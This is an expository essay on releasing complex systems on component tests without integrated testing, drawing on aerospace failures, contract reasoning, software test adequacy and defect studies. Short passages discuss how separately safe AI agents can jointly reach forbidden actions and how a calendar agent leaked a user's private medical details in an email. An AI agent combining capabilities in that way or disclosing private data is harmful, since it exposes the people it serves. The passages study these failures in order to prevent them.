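# Releasing Complex Systems on Component Tests Without Testing the Whole

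## What it means to release a system that was never tested whole

Engineers build and test complex systems in parts. Separate teams, often at separate companies, make the engine, the computer, the radio and the software, and each team checks its own work before handing it on. Normally, engineers then assemble the parts and test the whole system before it goes into service. In some projects there is no such test, or the test leaves out much of what service will involve. The people in charge must then decide whether good results for the parts are reason enough to release the system.

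A small rocket built to carry a satellite into orbit, for example, might be launched after each part has passed its own tests. The engine has produced the right thrust on a test stand, the tanks have held their pressure, the flight computer has steered hundreds of simulated ascents, and the satellite has responded to every command its makers sent. On launch day, the computer controls the engine for the first time, with the tanks supplying the fuel and the satellite shaking on top.

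### What the tests cover

A component test covers one part of a system, with the other parts absent or replaced by something simpler, as when a rocket engine on a test stand burns fuel from the stand's own tanks. An integrated test covers the assembled system with its real parts connected, as when a crew ties the fuelled rocket to the ground and lights the engine under the command of the rocket's own computer. An end-to-end test is an integrated test that runs the whole mission, which for the rocket means from the countdown to the release of the satellite. In an operational test, the intended users run the system under realistic conditions, so the launch crew takes over from the designers and works from its own procedures.

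The last of these terms, operational testing, has a legal meaning in American defence procurement. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* defines it as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of any weapon or item of equipment, or a "key component" of one, for use by typical military users. A test can therefore satisfy the law without covering a whole weapon system. Guidance from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions*, lists more conditions for tests that support a decision on full production, including typical maintenance crews, equipment that matches the production model, an adequate imitation of the enemy, and end-to-end testing.

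A stand-in takes the place of a real part in a test. Programmers have many words for stand-ins, including stub, mock and fake, and the software author Gerard Meszaros uses "test double" as the general term (Coding Horror, *Test Doubles*). Stand-ins differ in how much of the real part they reproduce. *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (White and Tilney, 2016), a manual that The Aerospace Corporation prepared for the US Air Force's space programmes, gives the example of the timing pulse that a GPS receiver sends once a second. An emulator sends a physical pulse down a wire into the next box. A simulator may only write a value into the software register where the pulse would have arrived, so the test would not reveal a fault in the wire.

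The loss of WIRE, a NASA infrared telescope launched in March 1999, shows how much differences between test and flight conditions can matter. One chip in the unit that fired the telescope's release charges behaved unpredictably for a few thousandths of a second at power-on, but only after several hours without power. Engineers had switched the unit on many times on the ground, but had never left it off long enough beforehand to trigger the fault. Their power supply also raised the voltage too slowly for the false signal to close a relay. In the system test, the device that stood in for the explosive charges did not respond to the first 23 milliseconds of any signal, and the false signal ended within 14. The power supply and the stand-in device were each reasonable for their own purposes, but they hid the same fault at two levels of testing. In orbit, with real power and real charges, the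 false signal blew off the telescope's cover, the frozen hydrogen that cooled the instrument escaped, and the mission ended.

The deployed configuration is the exact set of parts, versions, settings, users and surroundings with which the system will run in service, and it tends to change. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, a paper by NASA engineers and contractors on the Artemis programme of Moon missions, note that teams usually keep changing flight software until shortly before a mission, and often after it has begun. They want an independent assessment of every change made after the last integrated test, and a repeat of the test where the risk is too great. If a rocket passes its ground firing and then gets new software, it has, strictly speaking, never had an integrated test in its deployed configuration.

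### Degrees of wholeness

Most systems have some joint testing before they enter service, but hardly any are tested under conditions that match service in every respect. White and Tilney mention a programme that had all the hardware in place for its system-level test but ran the test scripts in alphabetical order, so the test bore no resemblance to a mission.

Gill and colleagues propose a way to grade such differences. Where two spacecraft must work together, a test of the real hardware of one against the real hardware of the other earns an A. Real hardware against a high-fidelity emulator earns a B, a high-fidelity emulator against an off-the-shelf one a C, and two off-the-shelf emulators a D. They grade separately how closely the test follows the planned operations and how well it reproduces conditions such as signal delay and noise, so that an A for hardware may stand beside a C for operations.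 For a rough comparison between very different systems, a single ladder is handier:

| Rung | What the test includes | The rocket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One part alone | The engine fires on a stand |
| 1 | Some parts joined, stand-ins for the rest | The flight computer controls the real engine; a simulator replaces the satellite |
| 2 | All the real parts, in the versions meant for service | The complete rocket fires while tied down |
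| 3 | The whole task at full length | Countdown, ascent and satellite release run in real time on the ground, with simulated flight conditions |
| 4 | The intended users | The launch crew runs that sequence from its own procedures |
| 5 | The real surroundings | A test flight |

A test on rung 1 is still a component test, though of a larger component. Integrated testing in the strict sense starts at rung 2, end-to-end testing at rung 3, and operational testing at rung 4, where the surroundings may still be simulated.

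Projects do not always climb the rungs in order. White and Tilney describe a small research satellite, STEP Mission 1, whose builders ran the real vehicle in a vacuum chamber through a simulated 102-minute orbit. They repeated this many times at different temperatures, resetting the clock to zero after each orbit. A separate test had shown that the ground station could send each type of command and read each type of reply. The programme's managers doubted that this proved the satellite could sustain normal work, so they paid for one more run of twelve hours on a representative schedule. About twenty minutes after the second pass through the low point of the orbit, later than any earlier run had reached, the onboard software let data from the secondary instruments overwrite data from the primary one, which was the reason for the mission. Nobody could have repaired this in orbit. The earlier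 tests used the real vehicle in partly realistic surroundings, but they missed the fault because they skipped rung 3. A fair description of a test therefore gives the highest rung it reached and any lower rungs it skipped.

### Tests that cannot happen and tests that did not

White and Tilney distinguish whether a test is feasible from whether it is practical, two questions that project managers easily confuse. A test is feasible if physics allows it in the proposed place, whatever the cost. It is practical if the resources exist and the test equipment will not distort the result. Firing a fuelled rocket stage while it is tied down is practical, and engineers have done it. Firing it in a chamber whose temperature and pressure change as they would during the climb is probably not feasible. Releasing the nose fairing and the satellite at the end of the firing is probably feasible but not practical.

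Some whole-system tests cannot be run. No army can stage a real war to try out a weapon, and no laboratory can reproduce the Moon. Gill and colleagues describe the two ways astronauts rehearse moonwalks. A rig that carries part of their weight restricts some movements, and a pool slows their movements too much. A country that has given up test explosions cannot set off a nuclear warhead to learn about the others in its stockpile, although its government could reverse that political decision. Far more often, the project could have run the test but did not, because money or time ran short, no suitable facility existed, the companies involved were far apart, or operators could not spare equipment already in use.

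The boundary between the two groups shifts with time. Gill and colleagues report that NASA first planned to check each International Space Station module for shipping damage at the launch site and then launch it. As the connections between modules began to look more complicated, managers added a campaign to join the modules and test them on the ground first. Had they waited until the early modules were in orbit, the test would have gone from expensive to impossible. The boundary is also unclear when a test would take too long. The large rotary joints that turn the station's solar panels needed lubrication that would last thirty years, but the designers had neither the time nor the money for a thirty-year trial, and there was no accepted way to speed one up. By late 2007, one of the joints' bearings had become so hard to turn that operators stopped the rotation.

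The limits also apply to single aspects of a test. White's 2008 briefing, *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, identifies what a realistic test can include for each phase of a space mission. When a satellite first has to find the Sun, a test can't reproduce the space environment, but it can reproduce the configuration, the timeline and the starting conditions. The impossibility of simulating space is therefore a bad reason to leave the timeline out of a test. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center takes a similar position in two consecutive rules, both worded as "should", in *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (NASA, 2025). The first calls for an end-to-end test in the final flight configuration, from the instrument's sensor to the ground system. The second states that nobody can fully simulate space on Earth, and that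 projects should identify each departure from flight conditions, understand its risk and reduce it.

Releasing a system without testing it whole leaves the same gap in knowledge whether the test was impossible or the project chose not to run it, and the system is no safer because the test was impossible. In both cases, the argument for release depends on the quality of the evidence used in place of the test. If the test was possible, the project must also explain why it was not worth the cost.

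### The decision

The people responsible for a system that was never tested whole have roughly three options. They can release it, delay it until it has been tested further, or release it in part. The rocket might carry a cheap satellite before an expensive one, and a payment service might handle one town's transactions before a country's. The U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* applies a version of partial release to weapons. A major programme may enter low-rate production, but may not go beyond it until the initial operational test is complete.

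White and Tilney weigh a proposed test by the serious flaws it would catch against its cost and risk. Put as a formula, a further test is worth running when

p × d × (L − F) > C

where p is the chance that a serious fault remains after the component tests, d the chance that the further test would reveal it, L the loss if the fault first appears in service, F the cost of repairing it beforehand, and C the cost of the test. That cost includes the delay, what users go without in the meantime, and any danger that the test itself will damage the system.

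The loss from a failure, L, depends partly on whether the system can be recalled or repaired after release. Nobody could retrieve WIRE, so L was the whole mission. Astronauts could reach the space station's solar joint, so they replaced the worn parts and applied a suitable grease. A software company can often withdraw a faulty version within minutes, but it may not recover money already sent to the wrong accounts. The cost of testing the whole system, C, depends on when the decision is made. Late in a project, a new test delays everything else, and Gill and colleagues observe that programmes often accept the risks of unrealistic environmental testing at the very end, when little time or budget is left to deal with them.

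The awkward quantity is p. A good record on component tests ought to lower it, and engineers disagree about how far.

### Two claims about parts and wholes

On one view, an assembled system should work if designers specify each connection thoroughly, then build and check each part against that specification. Large organisations depend on this approach to divide labour, and there are good reasons to trust tests of parts. They can push a part well beyond what service will demand, and they make failures traceable. Muller (2021), in *System Integration How-To*, warns that a system thrown together from thousands of components is certain to fail, and that finding the sources of the failure will be nearly impossible. Tests of the whole also have limited coverage. Gill and colleagues point out that flight software can meet an almost limitless number of combinations of conditions, and that a brief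 session on the real vehicle can exercise only a few of them. They add that few spaceflight failures have resulted from a lack of tests that combine environments such as heat and vibration, and they credit this partly to thorough screening of components.

The opposing view is that only testing the whole system shows how it behaves. White and Tilney, who hold a moderate version of this view, argue that space systems have become so complex that nobody can specify an interface across enough combinations of conditions. Component tests miss interaction faults, which appear only when two or more parts that each passed their own tests work together. Muller gives the example of two programs that each run well alone on a processor but become far too slow when they share it, because they compete for the same memory. On the space station's American laboratory module, a test that ran many activities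 at once crashed the main computers. The software had gone through a ground laboratory that simulated the data traffic inaccurately.

White and Tilney also report on 50 end-to-end tests of 23 spacecraft, all run after the usual checks of requirements and interfaces. Engineers found an average of about three and a half faults per test serious enough to impair the mission. The average ranged from 2.6 in 40 European tests to 9 in four tests of the Pluto probe New Horizons. These figures are evidence against the idea that careful checks of parts and interfaces leave few faults. They are weaker evidence that only a whole-system test would have found the faults, since a fault that first appears in an end-to-end test may lie in a single part whose own tests were inadequate.

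Both views fail in their strictest form. If only the complete system in its real surroundings counted as evidence, no rocket could ever make a first flight. Those fifty tests should have found almost nothing if sound parts and interfaces were always enough. People still disagree about whether a description of a given system's interfaces can capture every way its parts affect one another and, if not, how much it misses.

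Theory gives the conditions under which results for parts carry over to the whole, and defect records and accident investigations show how often and how badly those conditions fail. One such investigation covers Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose 2019 test flight failed to reach the space station. Missile defence systems and nuclear weapons have stayed in service for decades without the fullest test. Newer evidence comes from what developers of AI agents (AI models that surrounding software allows to take actions over many steps) test and how they release them. Certification rules show what regulators in several industries accept in place of a test of the whole.

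## Theory: when results for the parts carry over to the whole

Some properties of a whole follow directly from those of its parts. If no part of a rocket contains asbestos, the assembled rocket contains none either. Freedom from asbestos is a compositional property, meaning that the whole is certain to have it if every part does. Weight is almost as simple, since the rocket's weight is the sum of its parts' weights. Inspectors could check both properties at the separate factories where the parts are made, and weighing the finished rocket would only catch errors in addition.

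Whether a rocket reaches orbit depends on how its parts affect each other once they are joined. For a requirement like this, results for the parts apply to the whole only when combined with an argument about the connections between the parts.

### Contracts

A contract states what a part guarantees, provided its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Computer scientists call the step from contracts to a whole system assume-guarantee reasoning. Cliff Jones published an early version in 1983, for programs that run at the same time and can interfere with one another, and later authors extended it to machines that mix software with physical parts. For two parts, M and N, the rule has five premises:

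1. Whenever M's assumptions hold, M delivers its guarantee.
2. Whenever N's assumptions hold, N delivers its guarantee.
3. N's guarantee, together with the known facts about the surroundings, satisfies M's assumptions.
4. M's guarantee, together with the same facts, satisfies N's assumptions.
5. The two guarantees together imply what the whole system must do.

If all five premises are true, and M and N do not depend on each other circularly, the whole meets its requirement even if nobody has run it. Component tests provide evidence about premises 1 and 2. The other three are comparisons between written claims, so an engineer can check them without running anything.

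A water tank must never hold more than 100 litres, and water flows in at up to 4 litres a second. A sensor reports the level, and a controller shuts the inlet valve. The sensor's reports are guaranteed to be within 2 litres of the true level and at most 1 second old, assuming the water is between 5 and 60 degrees. The controller is guaranteed to shut the valve fully within 3 seconds of the first report of 80 litres, assuming the reports are that accurate and fresh. The first report of 80 litres means the tank held at most 82 when the level was measured. At most 4 litres can have flowed in since the measurement, and at most 12 more can flow in while the valve shuts, so the tank never holds more than 98 litres. Separate companies could have built and tested the sensor and the controller without any contact with each other.

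Now suppose that the sensor's makers calibrated it in still water and nobody recorded this. In the real tank the incoming stream keeps the surface moving, and the error grows to 5 litres. The worst case becomes 85 + 4 + 12, or 101 litres, and the tank overflows even though both parts passed their tests. The rule is still valid, but its first premise was false, and no test in still water could have revealed that. If the makers had listed still water among the assumptions, whoever checked premise 3 would have seen that the inlet violated it. The ground tests of the WIRE telescope rested on a similar unwritten assumption about how long the electronics had been switched off.

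Circular contracts, in which each part's guarantee depends on the other's, need extra care. For example, two programs might each copy the number the other displays, under a contract to display 0 if the other does. If both start at 1, they will show 1 forever. Neither has broken its contract, because neither's assumption ever held, yet premises 3 and 4 appear to hold. The usual remedy is to write time into the contracts. Each part must keep its guarantee at the start, whatever the other does, and at every later moment as long as the other has kept its own up to the moment before, so neither part can be the first to fail.

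Premise 1 covers every situation in which the assumptions hold, but a component test covers only the situations that somebody tried. A mathematical proof can cover them all, but it is about a description of the part rather than the part itself. In both cases, the quality of the argument depends as much on the contract as on the testing or proof.

### Contract tests between software services

Many software companies now release parts of their products on this basis every day. Richardson (2024) argues for this practice in *Services + End-to-End Testing = ?*. He is a consultant and author who trains companies in microservices, a way of building a large application from many small programs, called services, that communicate over a network. By his definition, a team can release its service independently if the service is ready for use after tests in isolation, with contract tests checking its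 connections to other services.

Suppose an orders service asks a payments service to charge a customer. The orders team records a sample request and the reply its code needs, such as a payment number and a status. In the orders team's tests, a stand-in returns that reply. The payments team's automated checks send the recorded request to the real payments service and confirm that the reply has the expected form. Neither team needs the other's service running. A change in the payments service that would break the orders service fails a test before release, whereas an ordinary stand-in can stop matching the real service without anyone noticing. The two teams are in effect checking premises 3 and 4 by example.

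Richardson calls end-to-end testing before each release an anti-pattern, meaning a common but bad practice. He argues that such tests are usually slow, brittle and complicated, so releases queue behind them. An organisation that insists on them has a "distributed monolith", an application split into many parts that must still be released together. Simple arithmetic supports him. If twenty teams each release once a day, the deployed configuration changes twenty times a day. An hour-long end-to-end test of each configuration would have to run for twenty hours a day, and a single failure would delay every release behind it.

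He concedes that thorough end-to-end tests give confidence that the application works. He also accepts that some organisations adopt them because tests of single services let too many faults through, but he blames this on bad design, such as unstable interfaces or too many tiny services. He recommends that those organisations merge services, to at most one per team in most cases, or go back to a single program. This comes close to making his claim true by definition, because any set of services for which contract tests prove insufficient counts as badly designed. He gives no figures for failures under either policy. The usual contract tests check the form of a few sample messages and don't cover heavy load, unlucky timing or anything the services share besides messages. The approach makes most sense where a team can quickly withdraw a faulty release.

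### Enough testing of the parts

Without contracts, a project might still hope that testing each part enough will also test the whole enough. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, examined what "enough" could mean. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when testers may stop. One such rule requires the tests to execute every statement of the program. A stricter one, path adequacy, requires them to follow every route through it. Weyuker listed eight properties that any sensible rule should have, two of which concern parts and wholes.

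Her axiom of anticomposition holds that, for some programs P and Q, a set of tests is adequate for P, and P's outputs on those tests are adequate tests of Q, but the set is not adequate for P followed by Q. In her example, P turns any number below 11 into 0 and any other number into 1, and Q leaves 0 alone and turns everything else into 1. The inputs 10 and 11 cover both routes through P, and the resulting 0 and 1 cover both routes through Q. The joined program has four routes on paper, but the two inputs follow only two of them.

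No input could follow the other two routes, so leaving them untested could not miss a fault. With a small change to the programs, it could. Suppose the first program sets x to 0 if a is 1, and to 1 otherwise. The second returns 5 divided by x if b is 1, and 5 otherwise. Two tests, a = 1 with b = 0 and a = 0 with b = 1, run every route through each program, and both correctly return 5. But with a = 1 and b = 1, the joined program divides by zero. The second program's author had assumed that x would never be 0 when b was 1, and had not written this down. A chain of 20 such programs, each with two routes, has 1,048,576 routes in all, although two tests can be enough to run both routes through every program.

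Weyuker noted that anticomposition fails for the looser rules. If tests have executed every statement of P and every statement of Q, they have executed every statement of the two together. The result carries over only because the rule does not require testing combinations. A company that measures its testing by the share of statements executed can therefore combine its component results, but the total gives no information about how the parts work together.

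Conversely, under the axiom of antidecomposition, adequate tests of a whole need not be adequate for its parts. Weyuker's example is a program with a sorting routine that only receives data already in order. However thoroughly one tests the program, the routine never has to sort anything. Anyone who later reuses it elsewhere gets a routine that has a good record, even though its sorting has never been tested.

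Weyuker defended these axioms by appeal to what a reasonable tester would accept. She argued that if anticomposition were false, testing only the lowest-level modules would be enough, which she called clearly unreasonable. Her paper is therefore not independent evidence that integrated tests are necessary, since she assumed that they are. Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, showed that several of the eleven properties proposed by then depend on one another, which makes them a doubtful foundation. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, accepted the two axioms as true but found them of limited use, because they state that bad cases exist without describing typical cases and cover only sequential programs.

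Rosenblum proposed judging the tests of a part by how a particular program uses that part. Suppose a part has four sections of code and a test set executes all four. The larger program reaches the fourth section with only one input, and the tests reach it with a different one. The tests are then adequate for the part in general but inadequate for the part as this program uses it. A test set can also cover every use the program makes of the part and miss a section that the program never reaches. For a release decision, that gap is harmless until somebody changes the program. Under Rosenblum's definition, component testers should find out what inputs the rest of the system will send and test with those.

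### Properties that fail on connection

For some properties, even a mathematical proof about each part does not establish that the whole system has the property. In the 1980s, computer security researchers were designing machines that people with different clearances could share. They wanted a property called noninterference, which requires that what uncleared users see reveal nothing about what cleared users do. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines whether systems with such properties keep them when connected to each other, and some do not.

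Two systems can each be correctly proved secure alone and still leak information when connected. For example, system A receives secret messages from outside and has a second line on which it sends and receives secret messages, adding dummies at random. At a public stop signal, A publishes whether the number of secret messages it has handled, dummies included, is odd or even. This reveals nothing about the real messages, because the dummies make either result possible however many came in. System B works the same way but has only the one line. If A's second line is connected to B's, every message between them counts once in A's total and once in B's. If A then publishes "odd" and B publishes "even", anyone who reads both results knows that an odd number of secret messages reached A from outside.

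The leak depends on the feedback loop in which B sends its dummies back to A. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection when there is no such feedback, and they gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it when there is. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), McCullough described a stronger property to require of the parts, "restrictiveness", which also limits what users can infer about secrets. If connected systems each have this property, so does the whole they form.

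Tools that programmers use have the same weakness. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, of Chalmers University in Sweden, found that two programs can each satisfy a security condition that several practical program checkers enforce, and still leak when they run side by side. The condition ignores information that leaks when a program gets stuck. Suppose that one program gets stuck if a secret number is 1, and otherwise sends a public signal. Another program, which knows no secrets, prints zeros until the signal arrives and then prints a 1. Anyone watching the pair can learn the secret from whether a 1 ever appears. A stricter condition, which counts getting stuck as a leak, does carry over to the pair. So a designer can sometimes make results carry over to the whole by requiring more of each part, but this rejects some parts that would have been harmless.

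Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applied the same idea to AI agents. He describes a system by its capabilities, which are things it can do, such as search a database or send an email, and by rules under which some capabilities together make another available. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives everything the system can reach. A set of capabilities is safe if nothing forbidden is within its reach. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined, and his example needs only three capabilities and one rule:

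- The capabilities are u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden.
- The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.
- One agent has u₁. The rule needs u₂ as well, so the agent can reach only u₁ and is safe.
- Another agent has u₂, can reach only u₂, and is safe for the same reason.
- Together they have u₁ and u₂, the rule applies, and they reach f.

In a real office, u₁ might be reading customers' private records, u₂ posting to a public website, and f publishing the records.

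Spera's abstract presents this as, to his knowledge, the first formal proof of its kind, but in discussing earlier work he writes that such non-closure "is not a new mathematical observation". Logicians knew it from their own rule systems, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. He claims novelty for bringing it to AI agents and for methods of checking combinations. He discloses a provisional patent on those methods, and he works at a company, Minerva CQ, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion that checks on single agents are not enough. None of this affects the proof, which a reader can check in a minute, but it is a reason for care with his wider claims. The widest is that no system of separately checked components can have a formal guarantee of safety, however carefully engineers design the components. The theorem shows only that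 the inference from safe components to a safe whole can fail where some rule needs two or more capabilities at once. Spera's own paper shows that it cannot fail in this way if every rule needs only one. A contract that barred the agent with the private records from passing anything to the agent with the website would also prevent the failure.

Spera's remedy is to list the minimal unsafe sets of capabilities, which can reach something forbidden but no longer can if any one member is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a set on the list. In the example, the only set on the list is u₁ with u₂. Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method for it. This is almost certainly a mistake. By his definition, one can check a set by computing what it can reach and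 then repeating the computation with each member left out, and his own algorithm makes each computation fast. The real difficulties are that the list may be enormous and that somebody has to know all the rules.

Rules that need several capabilities are common. In 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of AI tool use, Spera found at least one step with joint prerequisites in 42.6 per cent. Such a step is usually harmless, as when a travel agent needs both flight and hotel results to find the best price. Spera acknowledges that the figure does not show that any of these joint prerequisites led to harm.

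### Feature interaction

A feature interaction occurs when two features that each work as designed produce an unwanted result together. For example, a parent blocks calls from the family telephone to an expensive number, and a friend of the child sets his own phone to forward calls to that number. When the child calls the friend, the call reaches the blocked number. Neither feature has a defect, so testing each one separately would find nothing wrong. Calling this a bug in one of them requires first deciding which should take priority, and that decision belongs in a specification of the whole system.

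In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the concept to the tools that AI agents use. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she already has a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, she agrees, and it discloses the reason in an email to her colleagues, although all three tools worked as intended.

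Doshi and colleagues propose to write the missing assumptions down as rules and enforce them outside the agent, when it calls a tool. One rule is that no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. Another is that every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. They described the tools, messages and rules in Alloy, a language for logical models, whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data into an email. With them, it found no violation, and harmless sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying people, remained possible. This result covers only the modelled tools and sequences up to the set length. The researchers had not yet built a version to run with a real agent, and such a version would need trustworthy labels marking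 which data is private. They also limit the proposal to agents with a narrow task, arguing that nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that might be asked to do anything.

### How the numbers combine

Suppose a system works only if all twenty of its parts work, and each part works 99 times in 100. If the failures are independent, the whole works with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so it fails in almost one run in five. Dependence between failures can raise that probability to 0.99, if the parts always fail together, but can lower it only to 0.80, if no two parts ever fail in the same run.

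A much larger error can come from the 0.99 itself, because testers measured it with the other parts absent. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which might have an interaction fault. If every part were perfect but each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a fault, the chance that the system had none would be 0.999¹⁹⁰, or about 0.83. That is nearly as bad as a one-in-a-hundred risk in each part. Designers reduce the number of pairs that matter by limiting which parts can affect each other. Twenty parts in a simple chain have only nineteen connections, but if the parts share memory, power or heat, the other pairs matter again. Estimating how many pairs have faults in real systems requires defect records.

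How much a backup improves reliability depends on whether the parts fail independently. If either of two parts can do the job and each fails once in 100 runs, both fail together once in 10,000 runs if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if they always coincide. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined this problem for NASA, in systems where separate teams write three versions of one program and the system uses the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far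 more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent level.

Testing may not expose the error. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and that two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then estimate a failure rate for the system about 300 times lower than the true one.

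### The limits of testing the whole

Testing the whole system avoids this delicate reasoning from parts, but it has numerical limits too. If the system's true failure rate is q, the chance that it completes n runs without failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. When that chance is less than 5 per cent, statisticians claim 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below q, which gives the following figures.

| Testing of the whole with no failure | Claim it supports at 95 per cent confidence |
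|---|---|
| 4 runs | Succeeds in at least about 47 per cent of runs |
| 29 runs | Fails in fewer than 10 per cent of runs |
| 299 runs | Fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs |
| 2,995 runs | Fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs |
| 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years | Fails less than once in a billion hours |

So four successes in four trials are compatible with a system that fails half the time. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in all, instead of 299, to make the 1 per cent claim. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble conditions in service, and that nobody changes the system between runs.

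The last row of the table matters because designers of life-critical systems have set targets of that order. Butler and Finelli take a target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. A system that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing ten copies side by side would cut the wait to about 114,000 years. Some engineers hoped to shorten the testing by fixing faults as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied that method to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six faults. On the projected trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli quote the statistician Bev Littlewood's conclusion that even if a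 system had achieved such reliability, nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

There are exceptions, because the testing time needed depends on how many inputs the system handles in service and how fast testers can try each one. In Butler and Finelli's table, testing takes about sixteen months for a program that handles one input a day if testers can try each input in a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because programs that control machines in real time handle many inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

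A few whole-system runs are still very good at finding common faults. Four runs have about a 94 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears in half of all runs, but only about a 4 per cent chance of revealing one that appears in one run in a hundred. The first few runs of an assembled system therefore tend to be the most valuable, because they expose assumptions that normal operation regularly violates. No feasible number of runs will expose the rare combinations of conditions, so for those a project has to rely on separate tests of the parts, which can force unusual conditions, and on reasoning about the connections.

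### When component evidence suffices

In theory, a project can justify release without an integrated test if it can defend each of these claims:

- The requirement on the whole follows from the parts' guarantees, either because it is compositional or through an argument like the one for the tank.
- Each contract lists every condition on which the part's guarantee depends.
- Somebody has checked each assumption against what the neighbouring parts and the surroundings will deliver in the deployed configuration, and repeats the check when a part changes.
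- The component tests cover the inputs that the rest of the system will send, in numbers that support the failure rate claimed for the part.
- Wherever the argument multiplies the failure rates of backups, there is a reason to think their failures independent, such as separate power supplies for hardware. Separate authorship of software is not enough.

A reviewer can check most of these claims by following the argument, comparing one contract with another, and counting the tests. The second claim, that the list of conditions is complete, is harder to check, because a reviewer can confirm that every listed condition matters and still have no procedure for finding a missing one. Designers can make omissions less likely by giving the parts fewer ways to affect each other, for instance with separate processors or a narrow set of permitted messages. They can also reuse combinations of parts that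 have already served for years, since earlier users have probably run into the missing conditions. Neither protection is available for a new combination of parts with many shared resources, or for an agent whose task has no defined limits. In those cases only the designers' confidence supports the claim that the list is complete, and a short run of the assembled system is often the easiest way to find a missing condition.

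## Defect records: how many faults appear only when parts are joined

Programmers usually file a report when they fix a fault, and since the 1970s a few researchers have sorted such reports by cause. Their counts are the closest thing to a measurement of how often parts fail together, but most cover interface faults, a wider class than interaction faults. An interface fault is any mistake in how a part deals with something outside itself, while an interaction fault is one that gets past the tests of both parts. If a part sends a length in feet to another part whose documents ask for metres, a tester who had read those documents could find this interface fault by testing the sender alone.

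### Interface faults in two large programs

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. They examined 231 forms on which its programmers had recorded each change during 33 months of coding, testing and maintenance. They counted 215 errors in 96 of the 370 modules they studied (separately named pieces of code, most under 200 lines long) and sorted the errors into five classes. Interface errors, such as a wrong call to another module, made up 39 per cent, about twice the share of computation errors, the next largest class.

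They also found that programmers had corrected 155 of 174 errors, or 89 per cent, by changing only one module, counting repeated instances of one mistake as a single error. The two results are compatible, because a programmer can fix a wrong call by changing only the caller. For the same reason, the 89 per cent does not show that interaction faults were rare. In the water tank described earlier, engineers could stop the overflow by making the controller close the valve sooner, although the fault lay between the controller and the sensor.

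Short modules had more errors for their length, with 16 per thousand lines in modules of up to 50 executable lines and 6.4 in those of more than 200. Basili and Perricone thought the most likely reason was that interface errors are spread about equally across modules of all sizes. They acknowledged that the larger modules might instead contain more undetected errors. If their preferred explanation is right, dividing a system into smaller parts makes each part easier to test but leaves more of the faults in the connections.

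In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (1992), Perry and Stieg examined one release of an AT&T Bell Laboratories system with over a million lines of code running on many machines. They asked the programmers responsible for each fault report to classify it, choosing from 22 types for design and coding faults. Perry and Stieg grouped 16 of these types as interface faults, which made up 49 per cent of the faults and 56 per cent of the estimated repair effort. In an earlier study of a large real-time system, Perry and Michael Evangelist had put the share of interface faults at 68 per cent.

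The group of 16 is broad, and includes mishandled errors and misused data structures, which can occur inside a single part. Four of the types come closest to interaction faults:

- unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system (8.0 per cent);
- unexpected dependencies on work for other releases (4.4 per cent);
- race conditions, in which activities that share data are wrongly coordinated (4.3 per cent);
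- unknown interactions (0.7 per cent).

Together they account for 17.4 per cent of the faults. This figure is rough because a race can happen within one part, and some of the faults that programmers blamed on complex interfaces (another 11.4 per cent) may belong in the total.

Programmers could reproduce 78 per cent of the unexpected dependencies at will, so a few runs of the assembled system should reveal many faults of this type. Repairs took more than five days for 38 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent of the faults in low-level logic. Race conditions were the hardest faults to find, and programmers could reproduce only 12 per cent of them at will.

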